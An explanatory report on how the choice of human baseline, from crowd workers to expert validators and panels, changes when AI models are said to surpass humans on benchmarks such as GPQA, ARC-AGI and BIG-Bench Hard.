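# How the Choice of Human Baseline Changes the Date When AI Is Said to Pass Humans

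## What does it mean for an AI model to cross a human baseline?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use it to compare AI models, most often by the percentage of questions each model gets right. The percentage means little by itself, because 70% would be a poor result on a spelling test but an impressive one on research problems in chemistry. Benchmark makers therefore often report a human score for comparison, called the human baseline. Once a model reaches it, people start saying that AI has passed humans at the task.

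The date when AI is said to pass humans depends on the models' scores, which AI companies publish in quantity, and on the human score, which gets much less attention. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmark papers, found that 146 presented a human baseline and 305 did not. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, audited 101 reports on benchmarks that pose questions about images. Fifty-two had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of people who had produced it. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, used a checklist to assess 115 human baselines and concluded that the usual methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to measure the gap between models and people reliably. Reporting standards now call for more detail. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), for example, calls for AI developers to state how many people took the human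 test and how the testers recruited them.

### Who the humans are

A baseline's reference group is the people whose results produce it, and researchers can reasonably choose different groups. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) would compare AI systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) prefer the population of the whole world. Since nobody can test a random sample of humanity, they use language models to extrapolate from existing test data, such as the PISA school tests. Adults with a secondary education would presumably beat the world average on most written tests, so a steadily improving model would pass the world population first and the educated adults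 later.

In practice few benchmarks use either group. Most published baselines come from one of these sources:

- Crowd workers are people who do short online jobs for small payments, usually without special training in the subject.
- Validators are people, often specialists, whom the benchmark makers hire to check the questions, and the baseline is how often their answers agree with the answer key.
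- Exam takers sat a real test, such as a school or licensing exam, for their own reasons, and the baseline is a pass mark or a position among them.
- Rated competitors have a record in contests, from which a rating formula infers how likely each is to beat another.
- Hired professionals do the benchmark's tasks as paid work in their own occupation.
- An estimated ceiling is nobody's actual score: researchers calculate the highest result that real skill could earn, allowing for errors in the answer key.

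Charts tend to hide these differences. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) plots eleven benchmarks together by expressing each year's best model score as a percentage of the human baseline, so 105% means 5% above the human score. The 100% line represents the score of expert validators on one benchmark and of the best human expert on another. Reported expert scores can also differ for the same benchmark. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Stanford HAI puts the expert score at 81.2%, while Romero and colleagues put it at about 70%.

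Time limits, tools and the number of attempts also affect the comparison. When Kang and colleagues showed people each image for 80 milliseconds and asked the question afterwards, 13 of 20 models beat them. Only 6 did when people read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Those conditions need a separate study, and this report examines who the humans are and how their score was obtained.

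### From a score to a date

The other half of the comparison is the frontier record, the highest score any model had reached by each date. A new model that scores below the record doesn't change it, so the record can stay flat or rise but never fall. Krakauer (2026) calls this record the "frontier envelope" in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* and builds it from the scores of 39 models released between 2019 and 2025.

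The crossing date is the first date on which the best available model scores at or above a given baseline. On a chart, it is the point where the line showing the best model score to date first reaches a horizontal line drawn at the human score. Two baselines on the same benchmark give two crossing dates, and the time between them is the crossing duration. For example, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), computers needed more than 14 years to match an untrained person at sorting photographs into categories, and another 3 years to match a trained one. The date for reaching "human level" is therefore 3 years earlier if the baseline is the untrained person.

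How far the date moves follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose the frontier record stands at 50 today and rises steadily by *s* points a year. It reaches a baseline of *B* after (*B* − 50) / *s* years. If somebody replaces that baseline with one that is *d* points higher, the wait becomes (*B* + *d* − 50) / *s* years. Subtract the first from the second and everything drops out except *d* / *s*:

change in the crossing date, in years ≈ *d* / *s*

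In an invented example, a record of 50 that rises 20 points a year passes a baseline of 60 after 6 months and a baseline of 80 after 18 months. The crossing duration is a year because the baselines are 20 points apart and the record gains 20 points a year. If the record rises 40 points a year instead and the human baselines stay the same, it passes 60 after 3 months and 80 after 9, so the crossing duration halves to 6 months.

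The choice of baseline matters most when progress is slow or the candidate baselines are far apart. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions across many academic subjects, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives scores of about 44% for GPT-3 in 2020 and over 86% for several models by 2024. At that rate of roughly 10 points a year, two people who disagree by 10 points about the human score will disagree by about a year about when AI passed humans. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions across dozens of subjects, Stanford HAI reports a rise from under 10% to 38.3% in a single year, so the same 10-point disagreement changes the date by about 4 months.

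How far a change in the baseline moves the crossing date depends on how fast scores are rising near the baseline, which may be very different from the average over the benchmark's life. Scores often rise more slowly as they approach 100%. On MMMU, a test of college-level questions with diagrams and charts, the best score collected by Stanford HAI rose from 87.5%, for a Google model of November 2025, to 88.2%, for its successor in February 2026. Two models three months apart give only a rough slope, but it comes to under 3 points a year. At that rate, raising the baseline by one point delays the crossing by about 4 months, as much as raising it by 10 points does on Humanity's Last Exam. Stanford HAI's human figure for MMMU, the score of the best expert, was 88.6%, so the best model would already have passed a baseline half a point lower.

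The rule also assumes a smooth line, while the real record climbs in steps, one release at a time. Say a model scores 50 in January, another scores 58 in July and a third scores 72 the following January. Baselines of 60 and 70 then have the same crossing date, because the third model clears both on the day it comes out. Baselines of 58 and 59 have crossing dates six months apart. The formula would have given about five and a half months for the first pair and two or three weeks for the second. It works as an average over many possible baselines, and it can be off by the whole interval between two releases for any one of them. (Sampling error in the human score blurs the date further.)

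### Observed dates and extrapolated dates

People draw the frontier record on different vertical axes. A linear axis gives every point the same height. A logarithmic axis gives every doubling of the score the same height, so steady percentage growth looks like a straight line. A log-odds axis gives the same height to every doubling of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, which is 1 at a score of 50% and 9 at 90%. This stretches the region near 100%, where going from 98% to 99% halves the errors and so roughly doubles the ratio.

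Rescaling the axis doesn't change the date of a crossing that has already happened, because it moves the record score and the human baseline together and keeps their order. If a model scored 72 when the human baseline was 70, it passed the baseline on the same day on every scale. Rescaling can change the predicted date of a future crossing, because the prediction depends on extending the trend, and a straight line on one scale can be a curve on another.

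Take the invented benchmark again, with a record of 50 at the start and 70 a year later. A straight line through those two scores, continued on each kind of axis, reaches higher baselines after the following number of months from the start:

| Baseline | Logarithmic axis | Linear axis | Log-odds axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 17 | 18 | 20 |
| 90 | 21 | 24 | 31 |
| 95 | 23 | 27 | 42 |
| 100 | 25 | 30 | never |

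All three lines fit the two known scores perfectly, but the crossing dates they give differ by only about 3 months for a baseline of 80 and by more than a year and a half for a baseline of 95. The choice of axis therefore changes how much the choice of baseline matters. Raising the baseline from 80 to 95 delays the crossing by 6 months on the first axis and by 22 months on the last.

*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar distinction. It argues that benchmark scores can roughly rank models and show whether a model has reached a milestone, but that extending their trend lines is unsafe unless the units correspond to something real. A human baseline is a milestone in this sense, so the objection may undermine a forecast of when a model will cross it, but not the observed date of a crossing.

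Past scores also do not determine which curve to extend. Krakauer fitted several shapes to the records of five benchmarks. An S-curve fit best for two of them and a straight line for another two. For HumanEval, a programming test, the best fit was a curve that levels off at 104%, an impossible score. For the hardest part of GPQA, it was an S-curve that levels off at 92%, so it gives no crossing date for a baseline of 95%. Yet Stanford HAI reports a best score of 93% on those questions in 2025, which is above the curve's limit.

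The best-known dispute of this kind concerns METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the difficulty of a software task by how long it takes a human expert, and a model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), fitted an exponential trend to these time horizons and extended it to tasks that take a person a month. The trend fit the data very well, but METR acknowledged that the early part of an S-curve looks almost the same, and that without signs of leveling off nobody could say when a plateau would come. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's data and found that the curve's steepest point had already passed, in June 2025. An exponential trend eventually reaches every task length, but an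 S-curve may level off before it reaches the longest tasks, which would then have no crossing date.

Results so far favor exponential growth. In March, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, compared with about 5 hours for a model released two and a half months earlier, though the interval around the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Ge and colleagues had called continued exponential growth plausible and wanted mainly to show how fragile the forecasts were.

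The *d* / *s* rule still works on a logarithmic axis if both quantities are in doublings. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) considers what would happen if METR's human completion times were systematically wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another. The time horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or 1.2 doublings. At METR's original pace of one doubling every seven months, the date on which a model reaches any given task length would move by a little over eight months. It would move by about five months at one doubling every four months, the pace given in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

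## Who is the "average human"?

The "average human" line on a chart of benchmark scores usually shows the average score of whoever took the test. Romero and colleagues complain that AI researchers tend to use the people who are easiest to get, such as graduate students, collaborators and crowd workers. Such averages can be very low. The crowd workers who tried MMLU averaged 34.5%, on a test where guessing earns 25%. Two proposals from 2026 would replace these convenient groups with a defined population, either educated adults or everyone alive.

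### Educated adults

Burnell and colleagues give two reasons for Google DeepMind's choice of a representative sample of adults with a secondary education. The first is that testers should sample widely to capture the full range of human ability. The second, which favors a narrower sample, is that scores should indicate how well a system will do in real situations. Those situations call for knowledge and skills that people usually develop fully only as adults and sharpen through formal education. The proposal therefore samples widely among adults but leaves out children and people who never finished secondary school. Everyone in the sample would get the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI system.

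Burnell and colleagues would produce a profile instead of a single score. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition, and for each one they would calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms. They describe a system above the median in all ten as matching the cognitive capabilities of at least half the people in the sample.

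That is true of each faculty separately, but few people are above the median in all ten. If scores in the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. Abilities tend to go together, but even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 (and scores followed a bell curve), the figure would be only one in 11. "Better than the average adult at everything" is therefore a much higher standard than "as good as the average adult", and AI meets it only when it passes the average adult in the last remaining faculty.

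Nobody can work out that date yet. Burnell and colleagues see large gaps in the existing tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, and are still working with academics to build new tests.

### Everyone alive

Romero and colleagues build their estimate for the whole world in four steps:

1. They collect test questions for which they know what share of people answered correctly. The questions come from PISA, which tests 15-year-olds; TIMSS, a mathematics and science test for younger schoolchildren; ICAR, a public set of reasoning puzzles; UK Biobank, a health study of adults who were 40 to 69 when they joined; and ReliabilityBench, which 189 British and American residents took. They keep only questions that need no picture.
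2. They give a language model the question, a description of the people who took the test and the share who got it right. They then ask it what percentage of all living people would succeed. The prompt tells it to consider age, health, schooling and how much people forget after leaving school. For example, 19% of PISA students could work out a man's walking speed from the length of his steps, and the model has to turn this into a figure for humanity.
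3. They convert the estimated share, *p*, into a difficulty level, *L* = −log*ᴮ*(*p*), where *B* is the base of the logarithm. If *B* is 10, a question that one person in 10 can answer has difficulty 1, and a question that one in 100 can answer has difficulty 2. A question that half of humanity can answer is at about 0.3.
4. A language model also rates each question from 0 to 5 on 18 kinds of demand, such as knowledge or logical reasoning, by following a written rubric. Romero and colleagues compare these ratings with the levels from step 3 and choose a separate base for each kind. For knowledge the base is about 5, so each step up the rubric cuts the share of people who succeed to a fifth. For volume, which reflects how long a task takes, it is about 32.

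An AI system that can answer questions up to a certain level can then be compared with the share of humanity that can answer them. The population includes everyone, even babies and people with dementia, and Romero and colleagues concede that this may make "human level" easier for AI to reach than a baseline of healthy, educated people would. They answer that the choice only sets the unit, much as someone once had to set the length of the meter. Researchers can still place PISA students or any other group on the scale and compare AI with them.

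Step 2 is the weak point because the world figure is a language model's guess. Romero and colleagues tested such guesses by giving models the results of one subgroup, such as women or people from one country, and asking for the success rate of everyone who took the test. The five models they tried were off by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points per question on ICAR, 9 to 11 on PISA, and 12 to 16 on TIMSS.

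A simpler alternative is to skip the language model and assume that the whole sample does as well as the subgroup. The average error is then 6.8 points on ICAR, so the models helped there. On TIMSS it is 12.9 points, which is better than three of the five models and almost as good as the other two.

The check is also easier than the real task, because the subgroup is part of the sample whose score the model has to guess. The real task is to extrapolate from a group such as schoolchildren to all of humanity, and nobody has the right answer to compare with. The TIMSS results by country are particularly worrying. In a cluster dominated by Western and English-speaking countries, the models' estimates correlated at about 0.59 with the real results. In a cluster that included Singapore, South Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, the correlation was 0.02, which is almost no relationship.

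Romero and colleagues take this as a sign that the method's errors vary predictably with cultural distance rather than at random. That seems worse for a scale of the whole world, because random errors on separate questions largely cancel out when averaged, but a bias against most of the world's school systems does not. If that bias moved the human score on a whole benchmark by 12 points, the crossing date would move by more than a year at the rate models improved on MMLU, which was 10 points a year.

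### The average rater and the best rater

Even for the same group of people, the baseline depends on which of their scores is used. For each task, BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that Srivastava and colleagues published in 2022, reports both the average score of a team of hired raters and the highest score any of them got.

Google's PaLM passed the average rater in April 2022 on the combined score for 58 of the tasks, but stayed below the best rater. Suzgun and colleagues then picked out 23 tasks on which no earlier model had beaten the average rater, and called the set BIG-Bench Hard. Their paper, *Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them* (2022), gives scores of 67.7% for the average rater, 94.4% for the best rater, and 73.9% for OpenAI's Codex when prompted to write out its reasoning. A model had therefore already passed the average rater on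 BIG-Bench Hard when the benchmark came out in October 2022.

The higher baseline remained unbeaten for much longer. In June 2024 Anthropic reported 93.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about one percentage point below it. The crossing duration is therefore at least 20 months.

The "best rater" score of 94.4%, however, is an average of 23 separate top scores, which may have come from different people. Suppose Ann gets 90% on a logic task and 50% on a word task, while Ben gets 50% and 90%. Each of them averages 70%, and so does the "average rater". The "best rater" gets 90%, which is 20 points higher than either person's average.

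Adding more raters can raise the best score but never lower it, even if the new raters are no more able than the old ones. Burnell and colleagues considered asking AI systems to match the top scorer in their sample, but used the 99th percentile in their example instead because it is also hard to estimate how uncertain a maximum is.

### Crowd workers, testers and panels on ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks that the researcher François Chollet began in 2019. In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of colored grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the test taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Published scores for different groups of people range from about 50% to 100%, even though the puzzles need no specialist knowledge.

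The largest study of the first version, ARC-AGI-1, is *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), which recruited 1,729 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, paid them $10 each and gave most of them five tasks. On the 400 public evaluation tasks, participants solved 47.8% at the first attempt, 60.2% within two attempts and 64.2% within three. On the easier training tasks, they solved 76.2% within three. Any of these four figures could be reported as the average human score on ARC, depending on the task set and the number of attempts allowed.

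About a quarter of the participants on the evaluation tasks left before finishing. LeGris and colleagues estimated that the average score with two attempts would have been 52.4% if the dropouts had failed all their remaining tasks and 65.4% if they had solved them all. Individual results also varied widely, with 34% of participants solving every evaluation task they tried and 17% solving none.

At the other end, two people who tested the private tasks before the competitions began scored 97% and 98%, and together they solved every task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). They apparently had scientific or technical training, and two people are in any case too few to represent anyone else.

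Models crossed these baselines at different times. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best entry in the 2024 competition scored 55.5%. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on another hidden set, and 88% with far more computing power. That exceeded every version of the crowd workers' average for two attempts. If we assume that all the dropouts would have failed, the competition entry had already passed the average a few weeks earlier.

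The two testers' scores remained unbeaten for more than a year longer. At the end of 2025, the AI record was still about 90%, set by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro.

The earlier date, December 2024, is uncertain for two reasons. The crowd workers did the public tasks, but models were tested on private ones, which Chollet and colleagues say are generally harder. Crowd workers would probably have scored lower on those, which could put the crossing earlier. However, OpenAI never released the o3 preview. The o3 that customers could use scored 53% at its medium setting, below the crowd workers' average, so counting only released models would put the crossing later than December 2024.

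For ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of the same kind of puzzle, Chollet and colleagues tested people themselves. They had 407 members of the public work in a conference room for 90-minute sessions, and paid them $115 to $150 plus $5 for each task they solved. On the tasks included in the benchmark, participants solved 66% of the test grids they attempted, or 75% when averaged by task. The research group Epoch AI gives an average human score of 60%. These averages may include the easier training tasks. Based on the published chart of how many people solved each task, the average for the hidden tasks on which models compete appears to be about 53%.

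Even these people might have done better under other rules. An "attempt" meant any look at a task that lasted more than 5 seconds, so a participant who glanced at a puzzle and moved on was counted as failing it. The $5 reward gave people a reason to skip hard puzzles, since they could spend the same time on two easy ones. Education seems to have mattered less, as Chollet and colleagues found no clear link between performance and occupation, technical experience or mathematical background. The gap between crowd workers and the two apparently expert testers on ARC-AGI-1 may therefore be due as much to effort as to training.

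ARC Prize, the nonprofit that now runs the benchmarks, sets the human score for ARC-AGI-2 at 100% instead of using any of these averages, because each task was solved by at least two people. ARC Prize made this a condition for including a task ("two people in two attempts or less"), so the score is 100% by construction. On average, 9 or 10 people tried each task. The score shows that the tasks are possible, but not that any one person could do them all.

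The condition also lets through tasks that most people can't do. If 10 people try a task independently and each has a 20% chance of solving it, the chance that at least two succeed is 1 − 0.8¹⁰ − 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹, or about 62%. A task that only one person in 10 can solve still has a 26% chance of being included. A real team would have to agree on an answer, while the panel gets credit whenever at least two members are right.

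The averages and the panel give very different dates:

| Human baseline on ARC-AGI-2 | Score | When a model passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Average tester, hidden tasks (rough estimate) | 53% | December 2025 |
| Average tester, according to Epoch AI | 60% | January or February 2026 |
| Share of attempted test grids solved | 66% | January or February 2026 |
| Average by task | 75% | January or February 2026 |
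| Panel of at least two people | 100% | Not by early December 2026 |

In May 2025 the leading models scored about 3%. By the end of the year the record was 54%, and in February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 85%. The record rose so fast that the 22 points between the lowest and highest human averages change the date when AI passes the average human by about two months at most. The last few points are taking far longer. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a score of 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nine months after Deep Think's result. A single flawed task would keep a model from ever reaching the panel's score.

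The entries in ARC Prize's own competition, which have to run offline, were also slower. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that their best score on the private tasks rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in the results of December 4, 2026. That is above every average in the table, but the commercial models had passed those averages most of a year earlier.

### The median player on ARC-AGI-3

The third version replaces the puzzles with small video games, which ARC Prize calls environments. Nobody tells the player the rules or even the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) sets out a scoring rule that rewards solving each level in few moves:

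level score = (human actions / model's actions)²

If the human figure is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25% on the level, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. A model that takes fewer actions than the human figure earns a small bonus, which can offset a weaker level in the same game, but no game can score above 100%.

The human figure comes from members of the public who played each game once, without practice, in a test center in San Francisco. For each level, ARC Prize takes the median number of actions used by the people who completed it. A score of 100% therefore means that a model finishes every game about as efficiently as the median person who completed each level.

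That median leaves out the many players who got stuck. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for 25 public games, which are easier than the hidden ones. All 10 people who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of the 14 who tried another did. Across all 25 games, players finished in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. The typical tester failed to finish the typical game and would score well below the "human" 100%. The baseline is also a composite, as on BIG-bench, because the median player may differ from one level to the next.

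ARC Prize originally set an even higher bar, the second-best player on each level. It switched to the median because a lucky early choice could decide who came second. The switch added only about half a percentage point to scores at the time, but models were then scoring close to zero. The difference could be large for models with high scores. If the median player needs 10 actions and the second-best needs 8, a model that needs 10 scores 100% under the new rule but would have scored 64% under the old one.

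When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. On September 3, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test setup, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. With a setup that also preserved its earlier reasoning, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. OpenAI had argued for such a setup in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

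In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%, again with the adapted setup, as TecStudio reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). Mowshowitz gives its score on the standard setup as 70.3%, so the best model there was still about 30 points short of the median successful player. It had probably already passed the average tester, because that average would include everyone who never finished.

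## Which experts did models pass on GPQA, and when?

At least two models have been called the first to beat human experts on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) names o1, which OpenAI announced in September 2024. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) names o3, which OpenAI announced that December. Both sources are right because they compare the models with different experts.

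### How GPQA's makers wrote and checked the questions

David Rein and colleagues published GPQA in November 2023. Its full name is "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A", and its questions on biology, physics and chemistry should defeat even a clever person with a search engine. Each has four possible answers, so guessing earns 25%. The makers produced it in four steps:

1. A specialist who had a PhD or was working toward one wrote a question.
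2. An expert validator from the same field tried to answer it and commented on it, and the writer revised it.
3. Another expert validator from the field tried the revised question.
4. Three non-expert validators, who were specialists in other fields, tried it with unrestricted access to the web.

The project cost about $120,000. The experts earned nearly $100 an hour on average, and the non-experts could win large bonuses for correct answers. The non-experts spent an average of more than 35 minutes on each question, while a rough breakdown of the budget allows only about 15 minutes for each expert's check.

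GPQA has three nested sets of questions. The largest contains every question the writers submitted. The makers filtered it down to a main set of 448 questions, and then to the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. AI companies mostly report scores on Diamond, but some of the best-known human scores come from the largest set.

### Five human scores

On the full set of questions collected, the non-experts scored 34% and the expert validators 65%. Some of the experts' answers that were marked wrong were probably right, since this set includes questions with ambiguous wording or a mistaken answer key.

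The makers therefore read the experts' responses. In about a quarter of the cases where a validator disagreed with the answer key, the validator admitted to a mistake or described one. A quarter of the missing 35% is about 9 points, which raises the 65% to 74%. The 74% figure estimates the share of questions with a sound key, so some people treat it as a cap on meaningful model scores. Nobody scored 74%, because the figure includes questions that experts got wrong.

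In 2024, OpenAI recruited a new group of people with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions. They scored 69.7%, according to Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, the documentation for a widely used version of the test. The news site The Decoder reported that these experts answered questions in their own fields. OpenAI did not disclose in its announcement how many people took part, how long they had or how much they were paid.

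The highest expert score is about 81%, from the original expert validators on Diamond. Stanford HAI attributes it to "expert human validators" and gives it as 81.2% in a chart and 81.3% in the text. The same validators scored 65% on all the questions, 16 points lower than on Diamond, the subset reputed to be the hardest.

### How selection raises the experts' score

Diamond consists of questions that the expert validators got right and most of the non-experts got wrong. Reusing the same answers to measure human performance therefore overstates the experts' accuracy and understates the non-experts'.

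If all questions were equally hard and any expert had a 65% chance of answering each one correctly, two validators would both give the right answer to about 42% of the questions (0.65²). If the makers kept only those questions, the two validators would have a perfect score on the new set. A third expert whose answers weren't used to select the questions would still get 65%.

Real questions vary, so a new expert's score may also change. Removing questions with faulty answer keys makes the set easier for someone who knows the subject, while removing those that outsiders could answer makes it harder. OpenAI's PhD holders scored about 5 points higher on Diamond than the original validators did on the full collection, but more than 11 points lower than those validators did on Diamond. Selecting the questions would produce this pattern, but part of the gap may come from whom OpenAI recruited and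 how hard they tried.

Diamond includes questions that both expert validators answered correctly and questions that one got right and the other missed through a clear, demonstrable mistake. This selection rule guarantees the validators a score between 50% and 100%, however able they are. If their 81.2% score is an average over both validators, both were right on about 62% of the questions and only one was right on the other 38%, since 62 + 38/2 = 81. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes the rule as keeping only questions that both experts answered correctly, but the validators would then have scored exactly 100%.

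For non-experts, selection lowers the score instead. Three of them tried each question, and Diamond includes only questions that at least two of them missed, so their score on Diamond cannot exceed 33%. The filter would lower even the score of random guessers, from 25% on the full collection to 17% on the questions that passed, because one of the three guessers would be right on half of those questions and none would be right on the other half.

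A fresh group of experts avoids both distortions because its answers aren't used to choose the questions. OpenAI's 69.7% is therefore the best match for the Diamond scores that AI companies publish, although it is thinly documented.

### When models crossed each baseline

The original GPQA paper reported a score of about 39% for GPT-4. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) quotes 35.7% for GPT-4 on Diamond, with no worked examples in the prompt, and reports 50.4% for Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. The *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the record to 59.4% on June 20.

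On September 12, OpenAI published scores of 73.3% for o1-preview and 77.3% for o1. Its previous flagship, GPT-4o, had scored 50.6% on the same test. In December, o3 reached 87.7%.

The table shows when models first passed each human baseline, counting either any score a company had announced or only scores from models that customers could use. All the model scores are for Diamond, but in three rows the human baseline comes from people who answered the larger collection.

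| Human baseline | Score | First announced score above it | First released model above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts, all questions | 34% | By November 2023 (GPT-4) | By November 2023 (GPT-4) |
| Expert validators, all questions | 65% | September 12, 2024 (o1-preview and o1) | September 12, 2024 (o1-preview) |
| OpenAI's PhD holders, Diamond | 69.7% | September 12, 2024 (o1-preview and o1) | September 12, 2024 (o1-preview) |
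| Expert validators, all questions, after discounting admitted mistakes | 74% | September 12, 2024 (o1) | December 2024 (o1) |
| Expert validators, Diamond | 81.2% | December 20, 2024 (o3) | March or April 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro or o3) |

GPT-4 was already on the market when GPQA appeared, so AI had passed the non-experts by then. This is true whichever set of questions the non-experts answered, because even the lower GPT-4 score is above 33%, the most they could have scored on Diamond.

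The expert baselines of 65% and 81.2% are 16.2 points apart, but o3, which passed the higher one, was announced only 99 days after o1, which passed the lower one. The record was rising fast, by 28 points in the six months from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o3, or about 57 points a year. At that rate, a 16.2-point gain takes a little over three months, almost exactly the actual interval. If the record had risen by about 10 points a year, as it did on MMLU, the same gap between baselines would have moved the date by more than a year and a half.

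The record jumped from 59.4% to 77.3% on September 12, 2024, so any expert baseline between those scores has that day as its announced crossing date. OpenAI's figure for its PhD holders could therefore be 10 points too high or 7 points too low without changing the date.

### Announced models and released models

Counting only released models changes two of the dates. OpenAI announced o1 in September but released only a preview version, which scored 73.3%, one or two questions out of 198 short of 74%. The date for passing 74% therefore moves to December, when OpenAI released the full o1, assuming that version did about as well as the one OpenAI had tested. A gap of less than one point delays the date by nearly three months. When announcements count, raising the baseline from 65% to 81.2% delays it by only slightly more.

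The wait for o3 was longer. Willison (2024), in *Live blog*, reported from the launch event that only safety testers could apply to use it, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, planned a general release shortly after the end of January. OpenAI (2025) released o3 on April 16. The technology site Beebom gives the released model's score as 83.3%, more than 4 points below the December score but still above the validators' 81.2%. A smaller model released the same day, o4-mini, scored 0.2 points above the validators.

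Google may have passed 81.2% three weeks earlier. Stanford HAI dates Gemini 2.5 Pro to March 25, 2025, and Epoch AI lists scores of 86.4% from Google and 84.8% from its own tests. But Epoch AI doesn't specify which version of the model it lists, and Google updated the model during the year, so the scores could belong to a later version. Either way, released models took six or seven months to go from 65% to 81.2%, about twice as long as announced models.

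### One answer or the most common of many

A company can also raise a model's score by majority voting, which means asking the model the same question many times and counting only its most common answer. With 32 tries per question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 67.2% instead of 59.4%. That put it above the 65% baseline on June 20, 2024, twelve weeks before o1-preview, but still below OpenAI's PhD holders.

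Voting explains only part of the gain, since Anthropic also put five worked examples in the prompt for the higher score. Anthropic's earlier tests of Claude 3 Opus separate the two effects. It reports 50.4% with no examples, 53.3% with five examples, and 59.5% with five examples and voting, so voting produced about two-thirds of the gain in that case.

In OpenAI's tests, voting across 64 answers raised o1-preview's score from 73.3% to 78.3%. A customer willing to pay for 64 answers per question could therefore have used o1-preview to pass the 74% baseline in September. Voting raised the full o1's score by less than a point, to 78.0%. Neither model reached 81.2%, so the date for passing that baseline stays the same.

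The December score for o3 may also include voting. In the chart that Willison describes, OpenAI showed o3's 87.7% next to 78.3% for o1-preview and 78.0% for o1, which are the voting scores from September. If voting added 5 points for o3, as it did for o1-preview, o3 would have scored about 83% with a single answer per question. That is still above the validators' score and close to what the released o3 scored in April.

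Scoring single answers seems fairer than voting, because the expert figures are averages of individual answers. But both methods are in use. Someone who accepts voting and the 65% baseline can say models passed the experts in June 2024, while someone who counts only released models and uses the 81.2% baseline can put the date as late as April 2025, ten months later.

Without OpenAI's o1 models, the 65% crossing might have depended on who ran the test. Anthropic claimed 65% on Diamond for its upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, while Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs, give or take 3 points. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in test settings. Gaps this large are unusual. Epoch AI later compared its own scores with the reported ones for eight leading models from different developers and found no significant difference.

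### A team of specialists

GPQA's expert scores combine physicists answering physics questions, chemists answering chemistry questions and biologists answering biology questions. Nobody with a single PhD is an expert in all three subjects, so the term "PhD-level" wrongly suggests that the scores represent one person with a PhD.

The models' results were very uneven across these fields. OpenAI reports that o1 scored 92.8% in physics, 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. The physics score raised o1's average above the experts' combined 69.7%, even though it scored below that in biology and chemistry. The announcement doesn't break down the experts' results by field, so it is unclear whether o1 had passed the chemists.

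A single scientist who had to answer every question would be much easier to beat. OpenAI's subject scores and totals imply that physics makes up a little over two-fifths of Diamond. A physicist who got 70% of those questions right and 34% of the rest, the same rate as non-experts with web access, would score about 50% overall. On the same assumptions, a biologist would score lower because the set contains far fewer biology questions.

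Claude 3 Opus scored 50.4% in March 2024, six months before o1. This is only an estimate, but it suggests that, if announced scores count, using one typical PhD physicist as the baseline instead of a team of specialists changes the date when models pass humans by more than choosing between the 65% and 81.2% baselines does.

### The expert score in later publications

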